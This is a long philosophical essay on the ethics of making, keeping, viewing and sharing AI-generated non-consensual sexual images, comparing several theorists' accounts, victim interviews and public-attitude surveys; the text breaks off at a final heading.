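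The Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* compares a fantasy, a nude painting and an AI image. The person depicted may not have consented to any of them. People can share the painting and the AI image, but only the AI image looks like a record of something that happened. Like Koplin and Bhatia, the essay's author thinks making such an image is disrespectful even if nothing else follows, because the maker ignores whether the person consents. But fantasising about someone also ignores whether they consent, and most people don't think the fantasist owes them an apology. The argument from disrespect therefore needs to explain why making the image requires consent when fantasising doesn't.

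### Images that are "of us"

Benn starts with ordinary photographs. Suppose two people rent a holiday flat and have sex there, and the owner records them with a hidden camera. The sex was not wrong, because they agreed to it, but the owner wronged them by recording it without their consent. Benn concludes that a sexual image needs its own consent, separate from consent to whatever it shows. If so, it doesn't matter that the act shown in a synthetic image never took place, because the missing consent is consent to the image.

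Benn finds two connections that can make an image an image of someone. One is likeness, meaning that people could recognise the person. The other is material, meaning that the image comes from light that the person's body reflected into a camera. A blurred photograph of your feet is still a photograph of you, even if you couldn't pick it out yourself.

Both connections can survive editing. A secret nude photograph is still of the woman it shows after someone adds a filter, and Benn argues that no sharp line separates a filter from more drastic changes. Adding sexual content to an innocent picture turns it into pornography, just as moving a picture from a news magazine to a pornographic one might. Benn therefore holds that anyone who uses a person's likeness or photograph to make pornography needs that person's consent. Posting the picture online does not give that consent, and neither does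 accepting a website's terms and conditions.

This gives the woman shown a complaint that doesn't depend on harm, gender or whether she finds out. It also explains why she can complain about an image made from a picture of her, even if nobody would recognise her in it.

The argument is harder to apply when an image resembles someone but lacks some other connection to her. Benn says that likeness alone may not be enough, and borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant traces a line in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill but has not drawn him. Similarly, if one identical twin appears in pornography, people may recognise the other, but it is not clear that she can stop her sister. Now suppose a man types a description of his colleague into an image generator, without uploading a photograph, and adjusts the words until the result looks like her. Benn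 thinks the argument can explain why this is objectionable if he meant to make her recognisable, but leaves open in a note whether intention is enough. It probably should be, because the man, unlike the ant, knew whose likeness he was making and kept going until he had it.

A material connection without likeness is harder to judge. If someone takes one pixel from a woman's photograph and uses it for the skin colour of an invented person, she hardly has a complaint. Benn agrees but does not say when the connection ends. Image generators learn from enormous numbers of photographs, and if the connection never ends, Benn notes, everyone whose picture a developer used for training might object to any pornography the tool generates. A sensible limit would be to require that the maker used the complainant's picture in particular.

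Benn also says less about why sexual images need special consent than about when an image is of someone. Nobody needs a colleague's consent to draw a moustache on her photograph, so a sexual image must differ in some way that makes consent necessary. Benn relies on a comparison with sex, where consent plainly matters more than it does elsewhere. The comparison is attractive, but a sceptic will reply that making a picture of someone is different from having sex with them.

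### Authority over one's own image

Kirkpatrick tries to say what the missing consent protects. The argument relies on the concept of a bare wrong, an act that violates someone's right without harming them. If someone lets himself into your house while you are away, takes a nap and leaves everything as he found it, he has still wronged you. Someone who breaks a promise not to photograph you has also wronged you, even if you never learn of it.

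To explain such cases, Kirkpatrick draws on the philosopher David Owens, who argues that we have an interest in deciding what others may do with certain things, whether or not that would hurt us. A homeowner, for example, has an interest in deciding who comes in. Kirkpatrick thinks people have the same kind of authority over their image, including a right that nobody use their face or voice as raw material for software that generates new performances by them.

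Kirkpatrick uses forgery to distinguish this right from any interest in hiding the truth. Suppose A owes B £50, and B forges A's signature on a cheque for that amount. The debt is real, but B has still wronged A, because it was for A to decide whether to sign. Now suppose someone recreates a scene from a pornographic actor's released film frame by frame with a double, then puts the actor's face on the double. The video shows nothing the actor hasn't already done in public, but Kirkpatrick thinks the maker has forged a performance. Labelling the video as fake would not make it acceptable, just as admitting to a forgery does not make the forgery acceptable.

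Kirkpatrick considers the objection that this right forbids far too much. It might also rule out showing a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, painting a celebrity in oils, mocking a politician in a cartoon, or fantasising while looking at a yearbook picture, none of which seems to wrong anybody. Kirkpatrick answers that the painter and the cartoonist interpret a person through their own skill, whereas the AI tool processes the person's features to simulate her presence. The fantasist makes nothing outside his own mind.

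The line between interpreting and simulating is less clear than Kirkpatrick's argument requires. An artist can spend a month on a pencil drawing of a woman that looks like a photograph, and someone else can generate a crude AI cartoon of her in seconds. On Kirkpatrick's view, only the second person violates her right, though she might well mind the drawing more. A man who cuts out her face with scissors and glues it onto a magazine picture also works by hand, but he seems closer to the AI user than to the artist. Like the AI user, he took her picture and put it to sexual use, and Benn's account explains this similarity better than Kirkpatrick's.

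Private images raise a further difficulty, because Kirkpatrick traces the right to our interest in controlling what we appear to do in public, and the man who keeps the image to himself presents nothing to the public. Kirkpatrick rejects other theories because they explain only what is wrong with sharing, and this part of the argument is open to a similar objection. The comparison with trespass avoids this objection, since an owner's authority over a house does not depend on an audience. But people already agree that owners have that authority, and the sceptic doubts that anyone has the same authority over a picture.

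### The case that nothing wrong happened

Philosophers discussing harmless wrongs often cite the rape of an unconscious person who never learns of it and suffers no injury. Everyone agrees that this is a terrible wrong, so it shows that wrongs don't require harm. Kirkpatrick admits that private synthetic images do not produce the same agreement, because some people see them as fantasy aided by technology. The result is an "intuition stalemate" between these people and those who see a violation. Kirkpatrick's theory therefore aims to explain the wrong to people who already believe in it.

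The philosophers Story and Jenkins, who condemn sharing such images because it tampers with a person's social identity, also doubt that making one privately is inherently wrong. Karaian goes further and suggests treating these images in general as sexual fantasy, where consent plays a different role because nobody needs permission to fantasise about someone. But she includes published images, which stretches the comparison too far, because a published image reaches other people and affects the woman's life among them. The comparison works best for images that are never shared.

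*OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* (Räsänen, 2026) raises a different challenge, which also applies to shared images. Many people sell sexual pictures and videos of themselves on the website OnlyFans. Many of those who think this is perfectly acceptable also think that sexual deepfakes are a grave wrong, and Räsänen argues that these two views are inconsistent.

Räsänen compares two cases. Alex makes a sexual deepfake of Bella, and Charlie makes a non-sexual one of Diane, perhaps eating an apple. Both men post their deepfakes online without the women's consent, but nearly everyone thinks Alex did something worse. Lack of consent therefore can't fully explain the difference, and sex must be special in some way. But if sex is special because it is private and intimate, selling it to thousands of subscribers also looks wrong. Selling it would be fine if sex were no more special than eating, but then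 Alex did nothing worse than Charlie. Räsänen doesn't say which view to give up. David Benatar made a similar argument about casual sex and rape in 2002.

Räsänen considers several solutions, including the suggestion that sexual images are worse because they damage a woman's reputation. But in a racist society, a fake video of someone chatting with a person of another race would ruin their reputation too, and we would blame the racism rather than the chat. The suggestion also implies that if people stopped shaming women who appear in pornography, Alex would have done no worse than Charlie. Räsänen doubts that many would accept this.

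The weak point is the word "special", which can mean that sex ought to stay private or that it matters a great deal who decides about it. Only the first meaning gives a reason to object to OnlyFans. People's homes are special in the second way. If a woman opens her home to paying guests every weekend, a burglar still does something worse than a person who parks in her space without asking. She hasn't treated her home as unimportant by letting guests in, because she chose to do so. A woman who sells pictures of herself has likewise made a decision about her own sexuality, while a man who makes a synthetic image of her has made such a decision without her.

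Räsänen anticipates part of this reply. The philosopher Fiona Woollard has argued that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds. Räsänen answers that this could be true only if sex is special, and that OnlyFans would then violate what is special about it. The claim about OnlyFans doesn't follow, for the reason just given. But Räsänen is right to ask why control over sex matters so much more than control over what one seems to eat. Benn says that sexual images create a special demand for consent but doesn't fully explain why, and the right Kirkpatrick describes seems to cover the apple video too. Someone who believes that sex matters no more than eating has little reason to think a sexual image is a worse wrong than the apple video, but one can accept OnlyFans without believing that.

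None of this settles the disagreement over an image that can never leak. But the case for caution about images of invented children applies here too. Making the image may wrong a real woman, and a man who refrains loses very little, since nobody objects to his imagining it.

### Testing the accounts

The table applies each account to seven cases. The authors state some of the verdicts themselves, and the others seem to follow from their arguments. The last column assumes an ordinary file or drawing that other people might find. The other columns assume Öhman's conditions, under which the person shown never finds out and nobody can share the image.

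| Case | Degrading practice (Öhman) | Consent to images of us (Benn) | Authority over one's image (Kirkpatrick) | Disrespect (Koplin and Bhatia) | Risk of a leak (Danaher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sexual fantasy | Not wrong | Not covered, since there is no image | Not wrong | Probably not wrong | Not wrong |
| Pencil drawing of a real woman | Not wrong today | Probably wrong | Not wrong | Depends on how vivid it is | Slightly wrong |
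| Private AI image of a real woman | Wrong only as part of the practice | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The same image of a man | Less wrong, perhaps not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| An AI image that even its maker never opens | Unclear | Wrong | Wrong | Weak case | Wrong |
| An image made from a woman's photograph in which nobody could recognise her | Wrong only as part of the practice | Wrong, unless the link is too thin | Unclear | Probably not wrong | Hardly wrong |
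| An invented adult | Possibly wrong | Not wrong, unless training photographs count | Probably not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

The pencil drawing is the hardest case. Öhman thought it was not wrong, because men do not commonly use such drawings to oppress women. Danaher finds this reasoning too hasty, since a man might draw his colleague out of the same attitudes that Öhman objects to. Benn's formula covers any use of a person's likeness to make pornography, so by that standard the drawing seems wrong, which many people will find too strict. But those who excuse the drawing and condemn the AI image have to explain what difference the software makes. The best answer is probably that the two cases differ in degree. The AI image is usually more lifelike and easier to copy, and its maker usually works from an existing picture of the woman.

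An image that nobody opens is a good test of whether the act is wrong because someone looks. Kirkpatrick imagines a program that picks victims at random, so that the maker doesn't know whom he has made an image of. It is hard to say that he sees the victim differently the next day, so Koplin and Bhatia have little to object to. Benn and Kirkpatrick can still say that he used her picture for something she never agreed to. Whether that convinces people depends on whether they think the man who napped in the empty house did something wrong.

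Accounts that start from the person shown give no reason to object to an image of an invented adult, which seems the right result. Öhman's argument could still apply, since an image of an invented woman might belong to the same degrading practice. But as Danaher points out, it would then also be an argument against a great deal of pornography, including some that seems harmless to everyone who makes or watches it.

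Benn's account does best overall. It explains why the person shown has a complaint, treats men and women alike and does not depend on whether the maker was careful. It needs a clearer rule for when a connection is too thin to count and a better explanation of why sexual images are special. The risk of a leak is an easier argument to make to someone who doesn't share the intuition that an image never shown to anyone can still be wrong to make, because it requires no theory of wrongs that do no harm and applies to nearly every image people actually make.

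### The Hong Kong laptop

X could not have used Öhman's dilemma to excuse himself. Öhman's conditions require a guarantee that the women could never find out, and X, who kept the files on an ordinary laptop, had no such guarantee. He exposed the women to the risk of finding out when he made the files, months or years before anyone opened the folders.

Both of Benn's connections were present. X started from the women's own photographs, and the names on his folders would have identified them even if the likeness was poor. The folders also contained ordinary screenshots. Benn thinks an innocent beach picture can become pornography when someone places it on a pornographic website. If X kept the screenshots beside the altered images for the same use, Benn's argument might extend to them. That would be striking, since many people save pictures of their friends. If he kept them only as source material,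 they matter mainly as evidence of how he made the altered images.

The argument from disrespect is stronger here than it would be for a celebrity, because these women knew X and were entitled to assume that he saw them as friends and classmates. Öhman's point about gender also applies, since the people shown were women. But "B" complained about her own bodily autonomy rather than the position of women in general, and her complaint is close to Kirkpatrick's argument.

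Another student at the same university might do exactly what X did without anyone ever borrowing his laptop. The women in his images would lose no sleep and would still post on Instagram. X caused more harm than this student, and can fairly be held responsible for it, because anyone could have foreseen that a friend or girlfriend might open the laptop. But both students made the same images with the same disregard for the women's wishes, so X owes the women an apology for making the images as well as for leaving them where someone could find them.

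## Judging possession, viewing and sharing

Suppose the person who found the files on X's laptop had copied one and posted it in a class group chat. The woman shown would then have a complaint against X, who made the image without her consent, and against the person who posted it, who showed it to people she sits beside in lectures. A classmate who saved the image and another who passed it on would have wronged her too, though not to the same degree. X would share the blame for what they did, because he made a file that anyone could copy.

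### What sharing adds

The philosophers Story and Jenkins based their 2023 argument against sharing such images on a person's social identity, which is roughly who she is to the people around her. A woman may be strict to her pupils and silly to her friends. People have an interest in running their own relationships, which requires some say over how they appear to others. Story and Jenkins conclude that everyone has a right that others not tamper with their social identity. Someone who posts a fabricated picture of a woman having sex, without her consent, violates that right. Posting it is wrong unless a weightier reason justifies it, and such a reason is hard to think of.

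The right covers only things that matter socially. Story and Jenkins discuss a video that puts Jim Carrey's face on Tobey Maguire in a dull scene from *Spider-Man*. They consider the video innocuous, even if Carrey never agreed to it, because it doesn't change what anyone thinks of him.

A false rumour can also damage someone's social identity, but Story and Jenkins argue that deepfakes are especially worrying because of their "phenomenal immediacy", which makes them hard to doubt. Someone who hears a rumour can ask who started it, whereas someone who watches a video seems to see the thing happen. People often keep believing something after learning that it is false, and even a forgotten experience can affect how they treat someone. So a colleague who knows that a video is fake may still find it coming to mind in a meeting. This part of the argument is partly a guess, since Story and Jenkins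 found no study that tested it on visual memories.

Tampering, as Story and Jenkins use the word, requires intent. A man who keeps an image to himself may not intend to change what anyone thinks of the woman. They still find private creation worrying, because the image may change how he treats her and because the apps probably have a share button. But they say it is "not obvious" that he does anything inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick quotes that passage and rejects it. Both sides condemn sharing, so someone judging a shared image doesn't have to settle their dispute.

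The emphasis on intent causes a problem. Suppose a man forwards a synthetic image of a woman that he takes for a real leaked photograph. He doesn't mean to give anyone a false idea of her, so he hardly tampers with her identity in Story and Jenkins's sense. But he is no less to blame, because he believes he is exposing her actual body without her consent.

Sharing may also wrong the performer whose body appears in the video. Many deepfake videos put one woman's face on footage of a pornographic performer, who may have agreed to the original film but not to this use of it. Story and Jenkins think any complaint the performer has is about exploitation, because the footage shows what she really did.

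### Appearing to do what one never did

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), de Ruiter argued that a fake pornographic video wrongs a woman even when nobody else sees it. If so, damage to her standing with others can't be the whole problem. The maker of such a video plainly violates Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends, but so do many other wrongdoers. De Ruiter argues that this wrong is distinctive because it involves the woman's face. We recognise one another by our faces and think of our own face as ourselves, which is why surgeons and ethicists worried about identity when face transplants became possible. "Kate", a woman whose face someone put in a sex video, described a desperate urge to say "That's not me!"

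De Ruiter derives from this a right to digital self-representation. The right forbids others to manipulate recordings of someone's face or voice into highly realistic footage that presents them in a way they would object to. It doesn't let people control everything others show of them. The right explains the sexual cases well, but a politician who dislikes a realistic parody could also invoke it. De Ruiter holds that it also matters whether the video deceives viewers and what its maker intended, but gives no rule for weighing these against the politician's objection.

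Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe three harms to the person shown. The first is "virtual domination". Users of an early deepfake forum casually ordered videos of particular actresses in particular sex acts, treating the women as toys that would do whatever the customer wanted.

The second harm is that the victim has to respond publicly. According to a legend that is almost certainly untrue, Lyndon Johnson once told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs, knowing nobody would believe it but wanting to make him deny it. Rini and Cohen argue that a deepfake can force a denial far more powerfully. Even if everyone accepts the denial, the victim has had to talk publicly about something she had every reason to keep quiet about.

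They call the third harm "panoptic gaslighting" and admit it is more speculative. Someone could use a series of fake recordings to make a person doubt her own memory. In one experiment they cite, people who saw a faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated.

### How a known fake can injure

When Grok began generating undressed images of women on X, some users replied that the pictures were "no more real than a Tom & Jerry cartoon". Fisher (2026), in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, answers that emotions don't always follow beliefs. Someone looking down from a tall building may be terrified even though she knows she is safe. Philosophers call such emotions "recalcitrant". The British MP Jess Asato said she knew the pictures of her were AI, but they looked so realistic that she found them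 very difficult to see. Fisher adds that the motive behind a fake picture is real. Even if the picture is labelled as AI, the woman in it learns that somebody felt entitled to strip her.

Mahr puts more weight on motive and calls these images "visual coercion", meaning the use of pictures to intimidate and control. In 2018 someone circulated a fabricated pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in retaliation for her outspoken work. Few people believed it was real, but a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats followed. Mahr also points to DeepNude, an early app that could not realistically undress a man because its developers assumed customers would want to see women and trained it only on women's bodies.

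This account fits Ayyub's case better than a bored teenager's, because some people who make these images want to silence a woman and others hardly think about her. The teenager may still contribute to a climate in which women keep quiet online, but he deserves less blame than someone who sets out to create one.

For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 Australian adults about their experiences with sexual deepfakes. Fifteen of them, 11 women and four men, had been the target of a sexual deepfake or of a threat to make or share one. The other ten had made or shared one, or threatened to. The researchers recruited participants from a research panel, interviewed them by video call in June 2024 for an average of 48 minutes each, and looked for common themes.

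Like people whose real photographs leak, the targets described anxiety, shame, withdrawal from friends and fear for their jobs. But they also had to prove that the images were fake. "Taylor" found synthetic images of herself on a fake OnlyFans page. When she told one of her managers, who followed the page, that it was fake, he said he had thought it was a side business. "Stella" dreaded having to persuade a male police officer that the body wasn't hers. The man who sent her the images had insisted that they did show her, and that nobody else would know either way. These accounts closely match the forced denials and gaslighting that Rini and Cohen predicted.

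The people who had made or shared images mostly described doing so as easy and funny. "John" said that he and others hadn't cared about the woman's perspective because they assumed she would never find out. This doesn't excuse him, because he realized that she would mind and relied on her not knowing.

Fifteen interviews are enough to refute the claim that a fake can't hurt anyone, but not to show how often fakes do. The researchers looked for people with direct experience, and those whom an image barely troubled may have been less willing to talk about it. They also couldn't interview women who didn't know that images of them existed. The study had no comparison group of people whose real photographs had leaked, so its claim that deepfakes cause distinct harms rests on a comparison with earlier research. The researchers also can't always separate the effect of an image from that of the abuse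 that accompanied it. "Kim", for example, also received threats to kill her mother.

Larger surveys don't fill these gaps. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual abuse, but that category includes leaked real photographs and threats to share them. Estimates for sexual deepfakes alone range from 1.8% to 14.1% of adults, according to Flynn and colleagues. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of teenagers and young adults thought deepfake nudes harm the people shown, but their beliefs are weaker evidence of harm than the testimony of those who suffered it.

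### Would the injury fade if nobody believed the images?

People trusted pictures less before photography, and *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* argues that we could reduce the harm of deepfakes by becoming sceptical of all images again. If everyone assumed that any nude picture online was fake, the argument goes, no one would treat such a picture as evidence about the person in it.

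The interviews partly support this. If people were generally sceptical of such images, Taylor's manager would not have drawn his conclusion, and Stella would have had nothing to prove to the police. "Ashanti", who feared that an employer's background check would turn up an image of her, could have worried less. Scepticism would even help people whose real photographs leak, because they could plausibly deny that the photographs were real.

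But Asato's distress didn't depend on anyone being fooled, and the abuse of Ayyub followed a video that few believed. Scepticism would protect a woman's reputation far better than it would spare her humiliation. It would also do serious harm, because someone who really was assaulted on camera would find it harder to get anyone to believe the recording.

A defender could reply that everyone interviewed so far lives in a world where people still trust pictures, and that women might get used to fake nudes if that trust faded. This is possible, but no study has tested it. Even if women did get used to them, a man who shared such an image would still wrong the woman in it by ignoring what she wanted. It also seems unfair to ask women to get used to the images so that men can go on making them.

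### Keeping, looking and forwarding

**The maker who keeps the file** exposes the woman to the risk of a leak, and he disregards her wishes again each time he opens it. Deleting the file ends both, although it doesn't undo the making. Whether he should also tell her is harder to say. If he used a website or a cloud account, there may be copies he can't reach, and she may want to know so that she can watch for them. If he is sure that no copy survives, telling her may mainly ease his conscience while distressing her. But he is a poor judge of whether to tell her, because he has the most to lose by confessing.

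**Someone who receives an image without asking for it** has done nothing wrong by receiving it, or by looking long enough to see what it is. If she then keeps it, it can leak from one more phone. She encourages the sender a little if she says nothing, and a lot if she sends back a laughing emoji. Telling him that she doesn't want such pictures is briefly awkward, but he may hesitate before sending another.

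**Someone who searches for these images** is more to blame than someone who comes across one by accident, because he chose to see it. Finding them takes little effort, since Google and Bing returned deepfake abuse sites at the top of their results when McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) wrote their briefing. A man who pays for images or posts requests clearly encourages the people who make them. Someone who is one of a million visitors to a site hardly encourages them, and someone who opens an old file offline doesn't encourage anyone.

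Cavedon (2026) argues that viewing can be wrong without any such effect, because anyone who looks at child sexual abuse material violates the rights of the child shown. The same reasoning could help explain why it is wrong to view leaked intimate photographs and AI-generated abuse images. The argument is convincing when the picture records real abuse, but it is harder to extend to a synthetic image of an adult, which reveals nothing about her real body. She can more plausibly object that each willing viewer is one more person who sees her in a way she never agreed to. That objection does not apply to a content moderator, or to a friend she asks to check a website, because they look for her sake.

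**Someone who forwards an image** repeats the wrong of the first sharing in front of new people. There would be no point in sending it if everybody had already seen it, which is the usual excuse. Ashanti observed that once an image has gone to a few people, nobody can guarantee that it is gone, and each forwarded copy makes it harder to remove. A hundred people who forward it do her great harm together, though each may say that their own message made no difference.

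Someone who forwards an AI-generated sexual image can be more to blame than someone who makes one and carefully keeps it private, because the maker only risked the exposure that the forwarder caused. Good intentions excuse forwarding less than people expect. Someone who sends the picture to a group chat with the comment "look what they've done to her" has still shown it to everyone there, when he could have told them about it without sending it.

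### When to delete and when to report

Deleting an image is usually enough if the person shown is an adult who already knows about it and has the help she wants. Another report would add little, and keeping another copy can only hurt her.

If she doesn't know about the image, somebody should normally tell her. The news will distress her, but without it she can't ask a platform to remove the image or go to the police before a deadline passes. If the image is already spreading, she will probably find out anyway, and it is better to hear it from a friend. Whether to involve the police should normally be her decision. Research cited in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) found that victims of image-based abuse often tell only people close to them or post anonymously, so the friend may be the only person who ever offers to help.

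A recipient should go further and report the image if the person shown may be under 18. A child can't be left to decide alone whether adults step in, and the sender may have more images or more victims. Reporting is also right if someone is using an image to threaten an adult who can't safely act for herself. Anyone can report an image on a public site to the platform, though the person shown may have to make the formal legal request herself. One report may not be enough, since Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study of victims which found that platforms' reporting processes are often opaque, hostile and ineffective.

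Deleting an image can destroy evidence, but keeping it may be a crime, particularly if it shows a child. It helps to write down who sent it, when, and from which account. Nobody should forward the image as proof, even to the person shown. If it may show a child, the recipient should not copy it, and should contact the police at once and follow their instructions about the device.

### Threats with no image behind them

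Suppose a man tells his former girlfriend that he has a synthetic nude of her and will send it to her parents unless she comes back to him, but there is no image. He hasn't used her likeness or changed what anyone thinks of her, so none of the arguments about making or sharing images applies to him.

He still wrongs her, because he uses fear to take over a decision that belongs to her. A robber with a toy gun does the same to a shopkeeper. He also lies, but the lie isn't the main problem, since the threat would be just as coercive if the image existed.

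AI has made such bluffs much more effective. A woman who had never posed for a nude picture could once dismiss the threat. Now she can't rule out that an image exists, and if it doesn't, the man threatening her could make one that evening. Kim told Flynn and colleagues, "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out." "Zara" described constant anxiety about what somebody might share. The threat may even make a woman speak against her will, for example by warning her parents about a picture that nobody ever made.

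A threat without a demand is also wrong. A pupil who tells a classmate "I've made one of you" just to watch her panic frightens her on purpose and leaves her wondering who has seen it. If he admits the next day that he was lying, she still has only his word that no image exists.

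## Where the public draws the line

Öhman wrote, without data, that most people would condemn making a sexual image of someone even if nobody else could ever see it. Researchers have since asked more than 25,000 people about synthetic sexual images. Respondents usually judge sharing most harshly, creation a little less harshly and viewing much less harshly. The size of the gaps depends a good deal on what the researchers asked.

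### The first surveys

*Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) reports three studies, the main one with a representative sample of American adults. Respondents thought pornographic deepfake videos made without consent were extremely harmful, and they overwhelmingly wanted the makers punished as criminals. Labelling a video as fake reduced the harm they saw in non-sexual deepfakes, but not in sexual ones. In the scenarios they judged, the maker also posted the video, so their answers don't show what they thought of someone who made one without sharing it.

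For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in May and June 2023 in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States. The questionnaire first explained that AI can put other people's faces on pornographic actors. About 72% of respondents had never heard of this or knew only the phrase "deepfake pornography". Respondents then rated each act separately on whether it should be a crime, using a five-point scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely), with 0 meaning they weren't sure.

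Sharing deepfake pornography of ordinary people scored 0.68 points higher than viewing it, and viewing had the lowest average of all the acts. Paying someone to make a video scored 0.33 points higher than making it oneself, perhaps because people took payment as a sign of bad intent. Whether the video showed a celebrity or an ordinary person made little difference.

Respondents also rated the equivalent acts with real images. Secretly filming someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake of them, but posting a real image scored only 0.27 points higher than posting a fake one. The difference between real and fake therefore mattered about twice as much to respondents when they judged making an image as when they judged posting it. This makes sense if they think a hidden camera exposes a woman's real body in a way software cannot, while her colleagues may treat her much the same whichever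 kind of picture they see.

### How much milder people are on creation

In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 315 American adults, recruited through the survey website Prolific, to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The maker was either an intimate partner or a stranger, and wanted to harm the respondent, to entertain or to get sexual pleasure. The video showed the respondent performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something. Combining these options gave 18 scenarios, and each respondent saw three. For each scenario, they rated five acts on a five-point scale from "Totally unacceptable" to "Totally acceptable".

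The table shows the share of people who called each act somewhat or totally unacceptable, taking the median across all 18 scenarios. The last column gives the odds of a more favourable rating for each act divided by the odds for creation, so a figure below 1 means people judged the act more harshly than creation.

| Act | Called it unacceptable | Odds of a more favourable rating |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the video | 89.5% | 1 (the baseline) |
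| Sharing it privately, such as in a group chat | 94.4% | 0.47 |
| Posting it publicly | 94.4% | 0.26 |
| Reposting it publicly after receiving it | 94.2% | 0.42 |
| Seeking it out | 52.8% | 5.43 |

Only five percentage points separate creation from sharing. That understates the difference somewhat, because when nine people in ten already object to an act, few are left to object to a worse one. The odds, which also reflect how strongly people object, fall by about half for private sharing and by three-quarters for public posting.

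The percentages include videos of people playing sport, which many respondents didn't mind. They objected more to sexual videos. They objected least to creating one when a partner made it for their own sexual pleasure, but 82% still called that unacceptable. Only about 50 people rated each scenario, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

The maker's purpose also affected the ratings. Respondents were far more lenient towards entertainment than towards a wish to do harm, whether they were judging creation, sharing or seeking out. They were clearly more lenient towards sexual pleasure only when judging creation. They judged sharing for sexual pleasure about as harshly as sharing to do harm. One respondent explained the milder view of a partner's private video by saying, "As long as it doesn't get shared I think it's ok." People seem to treat sexual pleasure as a partial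 excuse only while the maker keeps the video private.

Two other studies had similar results. Brigham and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologists Dean Fido, Jaya Rao and Craig Harper, in which participants judged creating an image for one's own sexual gratification less harmful and less criminal than sharing it. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It's still abuse*, gave short scenarios to 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents strongly condemned these images in general, but found content made solely for personal use less unacceptable than content meant for distribution. They also judged images of an intimate partner more harshly than images of a celebrity.

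That last finding is compatible with the American study, where people were more lenient when the maker was a partner, because the two studies made different comparisons. Brigham and colleagues compared a partner with a stranger who did the same thing to the respondent, and respondents were no more lenient toward the partner if the aim was to hurt. Henry and colleagues compared victims. Someone can think that a partner has more licence than a stranger and also that betraying a partner in this way is worse than making a picture of a film star.

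The best-known British survey doesn't allow this comparison. In April 2025 the consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police's chief scientific adviser. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a quarter either saw nothing morally or legally unacceptable in making, selling, sharing or viewing sexual deepfakes of someone who hadn't consented, or felt neutral about it. Because this figure combines four acts, moral and legal acceptability, and two kinds of answer, it is unclear how it counts someone who is indifferent to viewing such images but thinks anyone who sells them should be jailed.

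### Milder still on viewing

In the American study, nine in ten respondents objected to creating the video, but barely half objected to seeking it out. They were stricter about sexual videos than about other kinds, but still judged seeking them out more leniently than creating them. In the ten-country survey, too, respondents objected least to viewing.

Brigham and colleagues suggest that many people don't appreciate the harm viewing does. They borrow the idea of "distributed responsibility" from the media scholar Charles Ess. He noticed that people who would never steal a record from a shop would download one illegally, because online they felt like part of an anonymous crowd. A man who watches a synthetic video that thousands have already watched may also feel like part of a crowd.

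Part of the gap may come from the question, though. In it, the person seeking the video had not received it from its maker but had, for example, searched online using a description of it. Such a person might not know that the video was fake or that the woman in it had never agreed. Respondents could reasonably have judged this person less harshly than someone who searched for a colleague's name.

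The same respondents were also lenient about seeking out real intimate images that someone had leaked. Of the 154 who had rated a sexual video made by a partner, only 45 called it totally unacceptable to seek out either the real or the synthetic kind. If people are lenient toward those who look for real leaked images, they are unlikely to be stricter about fakes.

People's behavior is consistent with their stated views. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, describes a second paper by Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and others, published in 2026, which found that 18% of adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes. Only 3.2% had made one, shared one or threatened to. The Umbach paper and the one by Henry and colleagues both report 7,231 respondents from those three countries, so they almost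 certainly draw on the same survey and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

This research hardly covers possession. The closest it comes is "personal use", which doesn't distinguish a man who made an image from a friend who was sent it and didn't delete it. South Korea punishes possession and England doesn't, so it would be useful to know what the public thinks about it.

### Men, women, age and pornography

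Women judge these acts more harshly than men do. In the ten-country survey, the difference was largest for viewing, at almost 0.6 points on the four-point range, and smallest for paying someone to make a video, at 0.37. In the American study, men had about two and a half times women's odds of rating creation more favourably, and about twice the odds for private sharing. For public posting, the difference was too small to be sure of.

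Men were especially relaxed when the maker was their own partner. Among men, the odds of a favourable rating were about six times as high for a partner as for a stranger, compared with less than twice as high among everyone else. Men also made up most of those who called a sexual video made by a partner a compliment or a harmless part of the partner's fantasy.

One explanation for men's leniency is that such an image harms a man less. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) argues that a fabricated sexual image exposes women to "slut-shaming" that has no equivalent for men. This seems more plausible than the idea that men are lenient because nobody makes images of them, since more men (1.6%) than women (0.7%) in the ten-country survey said someone had made deepfake pornography of them. In the 2026 survey, people who had shared deepfakes also more often said they had shared images of men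 (56%) than of women (41%).

These figures seem inconsistent with the Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues studied, in which most of the targets appeared to be women. Perhaps men often make crude pictures of their friends and share them in group chats, where researchers won't count them. Some men may also be more willing to report an experience they see as a joke.

In the Crest survey, the people who found these images acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography, to feel positive about AI and to hold views "aligned with misogyny". The survey can't establish that pornography makes people lenient, because younger men watch more pornography than most people anyway, and someone who already sees little wrong with using women's pictures this way may watch more of it.

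Age and sex are related to behavior as well as opinion. In the 2026 survey, 29% of men and 8% of women had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, and younger people were more likely both to view and to make them. Men more often reported amusement or arousal, while women more often reported sympathy for the person shown and disgust at whoever had made the image.

### What people think the law says

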